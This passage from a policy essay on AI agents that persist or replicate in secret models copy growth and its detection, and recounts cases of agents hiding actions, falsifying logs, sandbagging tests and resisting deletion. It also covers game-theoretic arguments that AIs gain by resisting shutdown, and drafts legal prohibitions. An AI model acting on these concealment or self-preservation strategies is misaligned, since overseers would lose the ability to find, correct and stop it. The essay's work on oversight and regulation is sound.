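e^(0.3*d*) × e^(0.1 × (30 − *d*)) = e^(3 + 0.2*d*).

| Removals begin | Expected copies after 30 days |
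|---|---|
| On the first day | 20 |
| After 7 days | 81 |
| After 14 days | 330 |
| After 21 days | 1,340 |
| Not within 30 days | 8,100 |

Each day of delay raises the final number by about 22%. A nine-day delay, as long as OpenAI took to learn about the Hugging Face break-in, would raise it from 20 to about 120.

A large number of copies may still be practical to remove. The model uses a removal rate per copy, so the removal effort grows with the number of copies, but a real team has a limit. If a team can remove at most 50 copies a day, it falls further behind every day once there are more than 167 copies, because 167 copies make 50 new ones a day.

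An undisturbed agent would pass 167 copies after about 17 days. If the team found it on day 10, there would be about 20 copies, and the team could clear them in a day. On day 20 there would be about 400, making 120 new ones a day, and the same team could not catch up without more people or a way to stop many copies at once, such as a model supplier willing to cut them all off.

Work also remains after the agent is found. Defense One reported that Hugging Face's engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools to investigate the July break-in, but OpenAI's safeguards against misuse blocked them. They turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

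### Why 8,100 is an upper bound

The figure of 8,100 assumes that every copy can always find another machine and either pay for or steal it. If only 1,000 suitable machines were within reach, and copying slowed in proportion to the share already occupied, there would be about 890 copies after 30 days. Copies that paid for their own computing would reach a limit sooner. At $24 a day for the cheapest chip in Palisade's tests, 8,100 copies would cost about $194,000 a day.

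Growth also makes hiding harder. Suppose somebody has a 1% chance each day of noticing any given copy. With average growth, one would expect the first discovery on about day 11, when there are about 31 copies. Even with a 0.1% chance, one would expect it by day 19. To stay completely unnoticed for 30 days, a replicator would therefore have to be very well hidden or grow more slowly than the model assumes. However, people can notice something without understanding it. OpenAI staff had seen a message board in May, and the agents were still using one in July.

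The copying rate is the most uncertain part of the calculation. The earlier estimate for television boxes was 0.16 to 0.34 new copies a day per existing copy. Over 30 days without removals, that range gives between about 120 and about 27,000 copies.

The delay argument is weak for an agent that makes no copies of itself. The forgotten database agent is as easy to switch off after two years as after two days, unless other software has come to depend on it.

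### What a clean record is worth

By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* included 25 cases that involved both overreach and deception. In five of the listed cases, the agent's actions could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent had taken effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

This was good news about the known incidents, but an incident with no surviving evidence would not have been on the list. A month later, some of OpenAI's agents were falsifying the records of their own commands.

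Concealment makes a clean inspection record less informative. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that an unauthorised agent is running on a company's computers, and an inspection then finds nothing.

- If the inspection would find an agent 90% of the time, the chance that one is there falls from 10% to 1.1%.
- If agents conceal themselves so well that it would find one only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 8.2%.
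- If the inspector considers both kinds of agent equally likely, it falls to 4.8%.

In the last case, a company with no hidden agents gets less credit for a clean inspection because agents elsewhere have learned to hide.

Hiding also makes safety tests less reliable. Reid and colleagues point out that a single example can show that an agent has an ability, but showing that it lacks one would require exhaustive testing of an agent that may be trying to hide it. An agent can therefore pass a safety test by holding back, leaving an accurate record of its behavior that misleads readers about its abilities.

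Safety judgements can also fail when a model hides nothing. Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that behind its models' break-ins, even though the company found no attempt by the models to hide what they did. The audits had evidently not covered the right situations. Anthropic has since added tests of such situations, including a misconfigured exercise that an agent cannot solve within the rules.

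Anthropic could learn from these incidents because it had usable records of them. If the models had falsified their transcripts, Anthropic might have drawn the wrong lesson and added the wrong tests. The records argument is strongest here because concealment can both hide a failure and make it harder to correct the methods that missed it.

### The objection that this is familiar malware

Some security practitioners see little new in a self-replicating AI. In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, an Engadget feature on Anthropic's October warning, Bonifacic (2026) called the threat "less novel than it seems". Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, told Live Science that the agent in Palisade's tests was "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described its actions as fairly standard steps in a break-in.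 Watkins considered self-replication less urgent than ransomware or stolen passwords, and worried more about criminals using agents to speed up attacks they already know how to carry out.

Watkins may well be right about the order of priorities. But ordinary malware also does much of its damage before anyone notices it, so the comparison with malware is hardly a reason to worry less about hiding.

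People can stop a traditional worm by repairing the weaknesses it was written to exploit. But Reuters reported a warning from Anthropic that an AI replicator could work out on its own how to attack unfamiliar devices. Repairing one weakness might then only lead it to exploit another. One expert told Scientific American that the Toronto worm study was a "wake-up call" to take AI's security risks more seriously.

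Criminals are also among the people most likely to run a hidden agent. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI expects models as capable as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in to become widely available without safeguards. According to Defense One, Calvin predicts that criminals will tell these models to make money by any means necessary. A criminal who gives an agent that instruction has a strong reason to hide the agent, even if the agent has no motive to hide itself.

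Practitioners add that defenders would see a model's weights moving across a network. This argument works well for large models in well-monitored companies, but less well for household devices, whose owners rarely watch their network traffic. An agent could also download the weights again from a public site, as many people do for ordinary reasons.

The essay *Personality self replicators* discusses agents that spread as text, without moving any model weights. Sending a 119-gigabyte model to each of 8,100 copies would transfer about 960 terabytes, while the same number of OpenClaw agents, at 50 kilobytes each, would need about 400 megabytes. The company supplying their model could still see the agents' requests, but it would have to distinguish them from those of its ordinary customers.

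### The objection that quotas already bind agents

Many Chinese experts think American scenarios of runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions", according to Geopolitechs, which does not name the experts. They argue that, in practice, people can set firm limits through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. This view is not universal in China, since Chinese scientists helped propose the 2024 red line against unapproved self-copying.

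The objection is strong for an agent that has to pay its own costs. With a credit ceiling of $100 a day, an agent could rent at most four of the cheapest chips in Palisade's tests. If each copy needed its own chip, there would never be more than four copies, however long they went unnoticed. Reid and colleagues also recommend limits on spending, computing and the number of copies, although they expect these to contain rogue replication rather than prevent it.

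However, quotas apply to individual accounts, so an agent that uses stolen accounts gets a new quota with each one. An infected television box may have no quota. Permissions can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents reached the internet from sandboxes that were supposed to have no access to it.

Limits can make a hidden agent less harmful, but they do not reveal one that stays within them. An agent that costs $20 a day could run for years under a daily limit of $100. The Chinese Opinions also call for tools to discover and block agents that break the rules, which suggests that officials do not expect limits to be enough.

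### The objection that open authority is more dangerous

Another objection is that concern about hidden systems distracts from AI that people deploy openly and give wide authority. The Institute for Security and Technology gives this view some support, since it expects loss of control to emerge gradually, most likely through models' influence on social and economic life and on decisions. Geopolitechs describes plans in China to use agents in finance, healthcare, government approvals and the courts. An agent permitted to help decide loans or court cases could cause harm much faster than a hidden agent on a rented server.

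METR's findings about rogue deployments do not cover agents doing authorised jobs in the open, so they do not show which danger is greater.

The main reply is that people can examine an open deployment, argue about it and decide to end it. Ending it may be hard once a court or a bank depends on the agent, but someone can at least propose it. Authority granted openly can also lead to hidden persistence. Companies had deliberately deployed the agents that METR assessed, and the access those agents had for their work was part of what made a small rogue deployment plausible.

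This reply justifies paying attention to hiding, but it doesn't show that hiding is the larger problem. A government that found every hidden agent would still have to decide how much authority to give the agents that operate openly.

### If every agent were in the open

To separate the effects of hiding from those of persistence, imagine that an accurate public register listed every AI agent and what it was doing.

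The records argument would be much weaker, because it is mainly about hiding. But a related problem could remain if agents kept accurate records that people could not read. Reid and colleagues warn that agents working together may drift from ordinary language into more efficient formats that people can't interpret without special tools, even if no agent is trying to evade oversight.

The control argument is also mostly about hiding, since people would know which agents to correct if the agents weren't hidden. They might still be unable to correct them. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic said that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. It would be just as hard to shut down if everyone knew about it. Anthropic advised people to prepare for a world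 in which such replicators are "here to stay".

Only part of the delay argument is about hiding. With a register, removals could begin on the first day, and the expected number of copies after 30 days would be 20 instead of 8,100. But the number would still double every week, because in this example copying is faster than removal. This growth comes from self-replication and would happen even if the copies weren't hidden.

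The accountability argument applies to open and hidden agents alike unless the register also names a responsible person for each agent. For example, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents in plain view, but according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents.

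## Telling harmful persistence from harmless persistence

A rule against hidden persistence would have to permit the morning assistant and forbid an agent that secretly copies itself to another company's server. Asking whether software is malicious, as people do with ordinary programs, works poorly for AI systems because the question does not distinguish between a person's purpose, a goal of the system's own, and an accident.

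Suppose an administrator finds an unfamiliar AI agent set to start whenever a company's server does. A criminal may have put it there to steal money, and the agent may only be following the criminal's instructions. The agent may have set itself to start this way against its operator's wishes. Or an engineer may have set it up for a good reason and forgotten about it. The entry in the list of start-up programs could look the same in every case, and the administrator has to decide what to do before knowing which explanation is right.

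### Why intent is hard to establish

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe an agent whose behaviour supports opposite conclusions about its motives. In February 2026 they gave AI agents email accounts, lasting memory and wide control over their own virtual machines, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks probing them for failures. One agent, called Ash, had published some researchers' names without asking. When one of those researchers demanded amends, Ash agreed to remove the names from its memory file and even to leave the chat server. But it would not delete the whole file, writing that it had to decline "if forgiveness requires me to cease existing as a coherent agent".

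That reads like a survival instinct. But days later, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it to delete all its memory and instruction files, and it did. Ash may have valued its own continuity but put its owner's orders first. Or the refusal may just be typical of what such conversations produce. Shapira and colleagues make no claim about what goes on inside the agent. Reid and colleagues also avoid such claims in their report for the Australian government. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean only that its outputs resemble those of a person planning.

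The researcher who demanded the deletion had no authority over the file, and Ash's owner could have deleted it or switched Ash off at any time. The refusal therefore did no harm, whatever caused it, but Ash's later obedience destroyed the owner's records.

### Five questions

A more useful test relies on facts that somebody other than the agent can check:

- **Who authorised it?** Permission has to come from someone with the right to decide about that machine, and it has to cover the persistence as well as the task.
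- **Can the responsible party see it?** It should appear somewhere they actually look, such as an inventory of running agents.
- **Can they stop it?** The best evidence is a recent trial in which they switched it off and it stayed off.
- **Whose resources does it use?** These include computing, money and accounts, and the people who own them should have agreed.
- **Does it stay within its task?** Somebody has to compare what the agent does with what it was for.

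The five answers shouldn't count equally towards a score, because seeing the system and being able to stop it matter most. People who can do both can usually correct the other faults. Persistence is harmless when all five answers are satisfactory. It is a fault to correct if the only problem is that the responsible party has lost track of something they could easily find and stop. It is harmful if the system uses the resources of people who did not agree, or if nobody responsible for the system can stop it.

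| Case | Authorised? | Visible? | Stoppable? | Whose resources? | Within its task? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service that restarts after a crash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its owner's | Yes | Harmless |
| Always-on personal agent | Yes | Yes, if the owner looks | Yes | Its owner's | Usually | Harmless |
| Archived weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, by deletion | The developer's | Inactive | Harmless |
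| Forgotten agent | Originally | No | Once found | The company's | Yes | Fault to correct |
| Welchia worm | No | Often only after infection | One machine at a time | Strangers' | Yes | Harmful |
| Agent built to be unstoppable | By its maker | Perhaps | No | Its own earnings | Uncertain | Harmful |

The question about stopping gets harder when several organisations are involved. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can govern the whole system only while it controls every agent in it. Once several organisations put agents into a shared marketplace, none of them can govern the whole system. But each can still stop its own agents, which is enough to pass the test, since the test does not require anyone to be able to stop all the agents at once.

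### Restarting, waking and waiting

A web shop's operator might set a computer to restart the shop's software whenever it crashes, so that customers can still buy things overnight. An administrator who ends the program directly may see it come back within seconds, which looks much like shutdown resistance. However, a person wrote the restart rule, and the administrator can find it and turn it off. The agents in the Toronto worm study also arranged to restart, but nobody had asked them to, and they did it on machines they had broken into. A law that banned automatic restarts would therefore prohibit the web shop's setup as well as the worm's.

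Always-on personal agents wake themselves far more often than a crashed service restarts. OpenClaw, the free agent program that Shapira and colleagues used, by default wakes an agent every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the owner gets no message. The agent can also run tasks at set times, as the morning assistant does.

This silence is convenient for the owner, who can still read the checklist and the agent's daily notes. But the agent can edit the checklist, so its work may drift from what the owner approved. The arrangement is harmless as long as the owner reads the schedule from time to time, but an owner who stops reading it may end up with a forgotten agent.

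Archived weights count as persistence only because they can be used to run a model again. A developer that keeps a retired model on its own disks knows the file is there, pays for the storage and can delete it. An agent might instead put a copy of the same file on a rented server without anyone's authorisation or the developer's knowledge. The two files would be identical, so whether the persistence is harmful depends on these circumstances.

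### Persistence that nobody planned

The engineer's forgotten database agent has never exceeded its task, but nobody would notice if it did. The company may also have changed its mind about who should have access to the database. The company should find the agent and either give it a new supervisor or retire it. Calling the agent malicious would lead people to look for an attacker instead of improving the inventory of running agents.

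An agent can also create this kind of persistence within minutes. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who did not own Ash asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background programs with no condition for ending and reported that the set-up was complete. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten files. Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop later, but it left the first two running and offered to build a larger version.

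This can be explained without malice. The researcher wanted a file watched, and Ash did it in a way that left two permanent programs on the owner's server, which nobody had decided should be there. By the five questions, a person without authority made the request and the programs used the owner's computing resources, but the owner could still stop them. This is a fault to correct, and it would become hidden persistence if the owner never found out.

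Two other agents agreed to remember all their conversations with a researcher who was not their owner, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. After the tenth, the mail server stopped working properly. The owner had received no warning that storage was being used up.

However, the agents rarely scheduled tasks for themselves unless their owner told them to, and they usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. When Ash and another agent, Flux, had to keep replying to each other, they stopped on their own after about an hour. The study was designed to find out what can go wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often things do. The agents also had broader permissions than OpenClaw's security advice recommends.

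Before that test, the agents' owner had panicked at what looked like an endless conversation and shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. The owner could stop what was happening despite misunderstanding it, which is why the test is whether people can stop a process, even if they misdiagnose it.

### A worm that repaired computers

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A week later, another worm, Welchia, began spreading through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's repair, so that neither worm could get in again. It was programmed to remove itself on 1 January 2004, or after 120 days. Judged by its programming, Welchia was about as benign as a worm can be.

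Welchia's traffic overwhelmed networks. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), it brought web services on 50,000 US Navy computers close to a standstill. The Navy had already kept Blaster out by updating its antivirus software, so Welchia, which was meant to help, did damage there that Blaster had not. The Navy also had Microsoft's patch and was about to install it that week, after spending the previous weeks testing it because earlier patches had caused problems.

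Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had also coped with Blaster, but that its network then could not handle Welchia. In September Welchia reached the State Department, where it slowed normal communications "to a crawl", according to a spokesperson quoted in Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*.

An organisation's delay in repairing its computers does not give a stranger the right to take them over. A defender of Welchia could point out that these organisations had been slow, which is a fair criticism of Veterans Affairs. One of its officials told Nextgov that there was "no excuse" for the unrepaired machines, since the order to repair them had gone out a month earlier. But the Navy had a reason for waiting that the worm's author could not have known about. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d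 and a review of defensive worms*, called a report of the Navy's troubles "the final nail in the coffin" for the idea of worms that repair computers.

Welchia counts as harmful, even though it stayed within its task. Its one good feature was its expiry date. Van Dussen (2004), a network operator who had followed the worm since August, estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* that people had cleaned only 20% to 30% of the infected machines. The worm apparently removed itself from the rest when they restarted in the new year. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, the expiry date ended more infections than the machines' owners did. An expiry date would be less dependable for AI, because an agent that can change its own code might also change the date.

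### An agent its maker cannot stop

Someone could deliberately launch an agent that nobody can recall, which Qu and colleagues call "launch-and-detach". An agent at the top of their four levels could keep running even if its operator lost interest or disappeared. They suggest someone might release such an agent for profit or as an open-ended experiment, and compare this to the early days of Bitcoin.

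Such an agent could do well on most of the five questions. Its maker authorised it, it might publish everything it does, and it could pay for every server it rents. It fails because the person responsible for it has given up the ability to stop it. Any one host can close an account, but the agent is built to survive that. A maker who could still cut off the money for every copy, through a shared wallet, would have a much better case that the agent is harmless.

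Qu and colleagues' most independent agent would rewrite its own strategy and code, so its maker could not predict what it would be doing in five years. If it started to cause harm, stopping it would require many companies to act together. Launching it can therefore be called harmful even if the agent never does anything wrong. No single person can switch off Bitcoin either, and many governments tolerate it, but its software follows published rules, and the people who run it decide whether to adopt a new version.

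### Hidden from outsiders

A system can pass the five-question test even if only the people responsible for it know it exists. This could be true of an agent that manages a person's medical appointments, or one that a bank uses to look for fraud without alerting fraudsters.

Openness to outsiders can be harmful in itself. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher with no authority over Ash obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number, but disclosed it along with bank details when asked for the full email. The details were fictional. A rule that required every agent to explain its work to anyone who asked would cause leaks like these.

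A hosting company usually needs to know very little about a system and does not have to read the customer's files, because it can see who rents the server and can switch it off. But the privacy of the person running a system has limits, because the owner of the machine it runs on must also be able to see it. A tracking program that someone secretly installs on a partner's phone is visible to the installer, but it still counts as harmful because the phone's owner did not authorise it and does not know it is there.

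### The case for giving AI systems legal rights

So far, only people have had an interest in whether a system continues. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law should also give some AI systems rights, mainly to protect humans. These would be future systems that are about as capable as people, plan ahead and have goals that people do not share. The argument does not depend on whether such systems are conscious.

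Today an AI system is property, so its owner may delete or reprogram it. Salib and Goldstein expect the owner to do so if the system's goals differ even moderately from the owner's, because a better-matched replacement is worth more. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist first, perhaps by secretly copying itself elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, where shutting an AI down counts as an attack. In their model, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, even though both would do better if neither attacked.

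| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, since it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be deleted seems more promising, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. Humans could still make an AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better. Suppose this moves an amount *x* from humans to AIs in the bottom-left cell. The AI prefers to obey only if *x* is more than 1,000, which is what it would get by fighting. Humans prefer this to leaving AIs alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold if humans start with 5,000 in that cell, but not if they start with 4,000 or less. The right would also be hard to trust, because humans would gain by withdrawing it later.

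One proposal is to give AI systems the rights that companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then, for example, trade a medical discovery for computing power to use on its own goals. Trade makes both sides better off, and an attack would end it. Suppose peace is worth 3,000 to each side and trade adds 300 a year. After seven years, peace has been worth 5,100 to each side, which is more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, so in this simple example trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

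An AI that could lawfully own its computing and choose its own customers would have less reason to pursue its goals in secret. It would no longer be using anyone else's resources, but it would be harder for people to switch off. Salib and Goldstein also leave open how to count AI systems, which matters when one system can copy itself and every copy might claim the same property.

The argument also depends on strong assumptions. In the model, all humans are one player and all AIs are another, and the result changes if the payoffs do. Salib and Goldstein think today's systems are too weak for this kind of contest, so the argument gives no reason to grant rights to current agents.

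### Keeping retired models

Anthropic has taken a much smaller step, which needs no change in the law. Its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The company also interviews models about their retirement and records their preferences, but it does not promise to act on them. Its documentation page, *Model deprecations*, says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

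One of Anthropic's reasons was safety. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means but behaved badly when it had no other options. Anthropic also mentioned users attached to particular models, research on older models, and the possibility that models have experiences that matter morally, which it called the most speculative reason.

Salib and Goldstein's doubts about credibility partly apply, because the pledge is voluntary and could end with the company. But storing a file costs little compared with keeping a model available to users, so Anthropic would gain very little by breaking the pledge.

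The first model to go through the full process was Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company kept the model available to paying users and gave it a blog, after it had expressed a wish to keep sharing its "musings". Anthropic staff review and post the essays. This persistence is almost completely open, though Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

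### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, thinks this approach is dangerous. In a September essay, *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) argues that AI systems are not conscious, do not suffer and have no preferences. He mainly criticises the document that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour, in which the company tells the model that its moral status is uncertain.

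The essay plausibly argues that a model trained on text saying it may have interests will probably talk as if it may, so its answers in a retirement interview are evidence of little beyond that training. Anthropic concedes part of this. It calls the interviews an imperfect method and says that the context and a model's trust in the company can bias the answers.

Suleyman also argues that a system that believes it has rights might come to see shutdown as an injustice, and that controlling such a system "may well be impossible". In the essay, Suleyman asks readers to imagine the Hugging Face agents with that belief. He said in December that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

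The Hugging Face incident is weak support for this prediction. The agents mostly hid things to fool a scorer, which shows that agents can conceal their actions without any apparent belief in their own rights. Such a belief might make matters worse, but the incident did not test that. Anthropic's recent models no longer blackmail anyone in the replacement test. That counts only slightly against Suleyman, because the company trained its models to avoid such behaviour and they often suspect they are being tested.

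Suleyman opposes rights for AI systems partly because they are not conscious, whereas Salib and Goldstein set the question of consciousness aside. Salib and Goldstein assume that capable systems will have goals that conflict with ours whatever we tell them, so it makes sense to offer these systems a peaceful way to pursue those goals. Suleyman worries that talk of rights would create that conflict. If Suleyman is right, a developer could still store old weights for research but shouldn't teach a model that it is owed this.

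### Would open preservation reduce secret preservation?

The earlier example of an agent facing shutdown shows roughly what a pledge would have to achieve. Staying on was worth 10 to the agent. Hiding worked 20% of the time and carried a penalty of 1 when it failed, while open objection worked 5% of the time and carried no penalty. Let *w* be the value to the agent of having its weights kept after shutdown.

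| Choice | No pledge | Weights kept whatever it does | Weights kept unless it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | *w* | *w* |
| Object openly | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.95*w* | 0.5 + 0.95*w* |
| Hide | 1.2 | 1.2 + 0.8*w* | 1.2 |

If the developer keeps the weights whatever the agent does, hiding remains the best choice until *w* reaches about 4.7, nearly half the value of staying on, because an agent caught hiding loses little when its weights are safe anyway. If hiding forfeits the pledge, hiding stops being the best choice once *w* reaches about 0.74. Both thresholds double for an agent that thinks the pledge has a 50% chance of being kept.

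Anthropic's pledge makes no exception for models that misbehave, so it resembles the policy in the middle column. On these numbers, a forfeiture rule would deter hiding better than such a pledge, but it would also require the developer to delete the model that investigators most need to study.

It is unclear whether an archived copy of its weights would be worth anything to a model. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested restarting old models from time to time because this would better satisfy a wish for self-preservation. That may be true of a model that wants to run, if any model does.

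The available evidence is indirect. Claude Opus 4's preference for ethical means suggests that giving a model a way to object might reduce bad behaviour, but that is different from storing its weights. In their interviews, Opus 3 said it was at peace with its retirement and Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral, though Suleyman's point about training applies to both. Results on Anthropic's blackmail test began to improve with Haiku 4.5, which came out shortly before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started the improvement.

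In a direct experiment, researchers would randomly tell each copy of a model that its developer will delete its weights, store them, or store them and run them occasionally. They would then give each copy a chance to copy itself in secret. Anthropic reported no such comparison when it announced the pledge. The experiment would be difficult to run on recent Claude models because they may have learned about the pledge in training and might not believe a threat of deletion.

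Even a favourable result would apply only to a model that values its own weights. An agent that persists to finish a task gains nothing from having its weights archived, because nobody will load them to finish that task. For such an agent, a reliable way to hand unfinished work to a successor would probably do more than a promise to store its weights.

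## How a prohibition could be worded

A workable prohibition on hidden persistence has to specify whom it binds, what conduct it bans, what the person must have known, what it exempts and what happens after a breach. A court would struggle to apply a sentence such as "no AI system may keep itself running in secret", because a program cannot be fined and it is unclear whether the ban covers a forgotten agent, a backup or a test. Few legal texts deal with hidden persistence directly, but recent proposals on AI and older laws on spyware settle some of these points in ways a drafter could copy or avoid.

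### Who is bound, and what they must know

A legal duty works by giving somebody a reason to act differently. An AI system owns nothing that a court could take, and a shutdown order would do little to deter an agent that already expects to be shut down. The duty therefore has to fall on the people and organizations responsible for the system, who differ in what they can do.

| Party | What it can usually do | What it usually cannot do |
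|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train and test the model, and cut off customers of a closed model | See agents on other people's machines, or recall published weights |
| Operator | List its agents, supervise them and switch them off | Change how the model behaves |
| Owner of the machine | Decide which programs may run | Recognise a disguised agent, if the owner is a private person |
| Host | See who rents a server, and close the account | Know what each customer's programs are for |

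If only developers had a duty, the law would not cover the engineer's forgotten database agent, because the developer does not know it exists. A duty on operators alone would not cover an agent that starts a copy of itself somewhere else. If all four parties share one general duty, each may assume that another is fulfilling it, so a drafter would do better to give each party a specific task.

The rule also has to state what the party must have known. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hidden agent is running on a company's computers, a 50% chance that outsiders would trace such an agent to the company, and a fine of $2 million.

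- If the company is liable only for agents it knows about, it can avoid the fine by never looking.
- If it is liable whatever it knew, it faces an expected fine of $100,000 (0.1 × 0.5 × $2 million). A search that finds and removes 90% of such agents saves it $90,000.
- If it is liable only when it failed to take reasonable care, a proper search saves it the full $100,000, even if the search misses something.

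On these numbers, a standard of reasonable care gives the company the strongest reason to search. But somebody has to decide what counts as a proper search, and companies will argue for a cheap one.

### Banning an ability or banning an act

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 wanted to limit what AI systems are able to do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid any system "able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly gave it their "approval and assistance". The red line also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

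For hidden persistence, a ban on the ability has an advantage over a ban on the act, because inspectors can test for an ability before release, while a hidden act may never be discovered. IDAIS would also require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the line.

Read literally, though, the ban would cover models that anyone can already download. In Palisade's tests, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters installed its own weights on another machine in 27% of all runs. The targets were easy, but the ban makes no exception for that. A government could forbid new models with this ability, but it could not recall copies people already have.

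A prohibition on models "able" to copy themselves would also need to specify a success rate over a set number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 6% of attempts looks nearly incapable, yet it has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts (1 − 0.94¹²). Ability depends on the model's surroundings too, since a model that cannot copy anything without tools can copy itself easily once an operator gives it a command line and a spare server.

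The phrase "approval and assistance" causes a smaller problem. An owner who asks an agent to set up a second copy overnight has approved the copy but has not assisted in making it, so the agent would breach the red line by doing what its owner asked.

A drafter could instead ban the act. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), an article by nine members of one of the forum's expert councils, including Stuart Russell, distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI by people from unacceptable behaviour by AI systems. One of its example red lines for behaviour is that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The nine stress that they do not necessarily advocate putting any of their examples into law.

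They also propose three properties of a good red line: the banned behaviour is well defined and measurable, a violation is obviously unacceptable, and the line applies everywhere. Their self-replication example does not meet these criteria very well. An agent that manages a company's servers might, with permission, start another copy of itself at a busy time and stop it an hour later. The agent would have copied itself autonomously, but few people would call that a severe harm. Elsewhere in the article they write of "unauthorized self-replication", and adding "unauthorized" to the red line would solve most of the problem. However, judging a violation would then require finding out who had the right to authorise the copy, as well as what the AI system did.

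Penalties also apply only after a violation. The World Economic Forum article therefore suggests combining them with design requirements that apply before release, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use. For hidden persistence, the most useful requirement of this kind may be for a company to show in a trial that it can find and stop its agents, which is easier than proving that an agent could never copy itself.

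### The deadline at the end of 2026

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which now has over 300 individual signatories. It urges governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign lists possible red lines without endorsing any particular one. According to Blog Watch's *AI red lines*, the list includes a ban on self-replication without explicit human authorisation and a "termination principle" requiring that people be able to shut a system down immediately if they lose control of it.

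The call's explanation mixes up the two approaches. It divides red lines into those on uses and those on behaviours, but defines behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which is closer to an ability than an act. Negotiators would have to choose between banning the ability and banning the act, since only a ban on the ability would cover the Qwen model.

By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. They had moved towards testing and oversight, but with no agreed list of prohibitions:

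- In early September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).
- Later that month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported.
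- In November, participants at a summit in Barbados urged support for an international initiative to keep such models under human control. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year.

Guterres's timetable runs almost a year past the call's deadline. The United States, where several leading developers are based, is also a large obstacle. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Binding wording is more likely to come from national or state law in the near term.

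### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is the American proposal closest to a rule on hidden persistence. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The details below come from a print dated 13 July, but the introduced version has the same main thresholds, deadlines and penalties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

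The bill would not ban hidden persistence. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems, and to report certain incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Four kinds of event would count as a "covered incident":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
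- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of loss of control include changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

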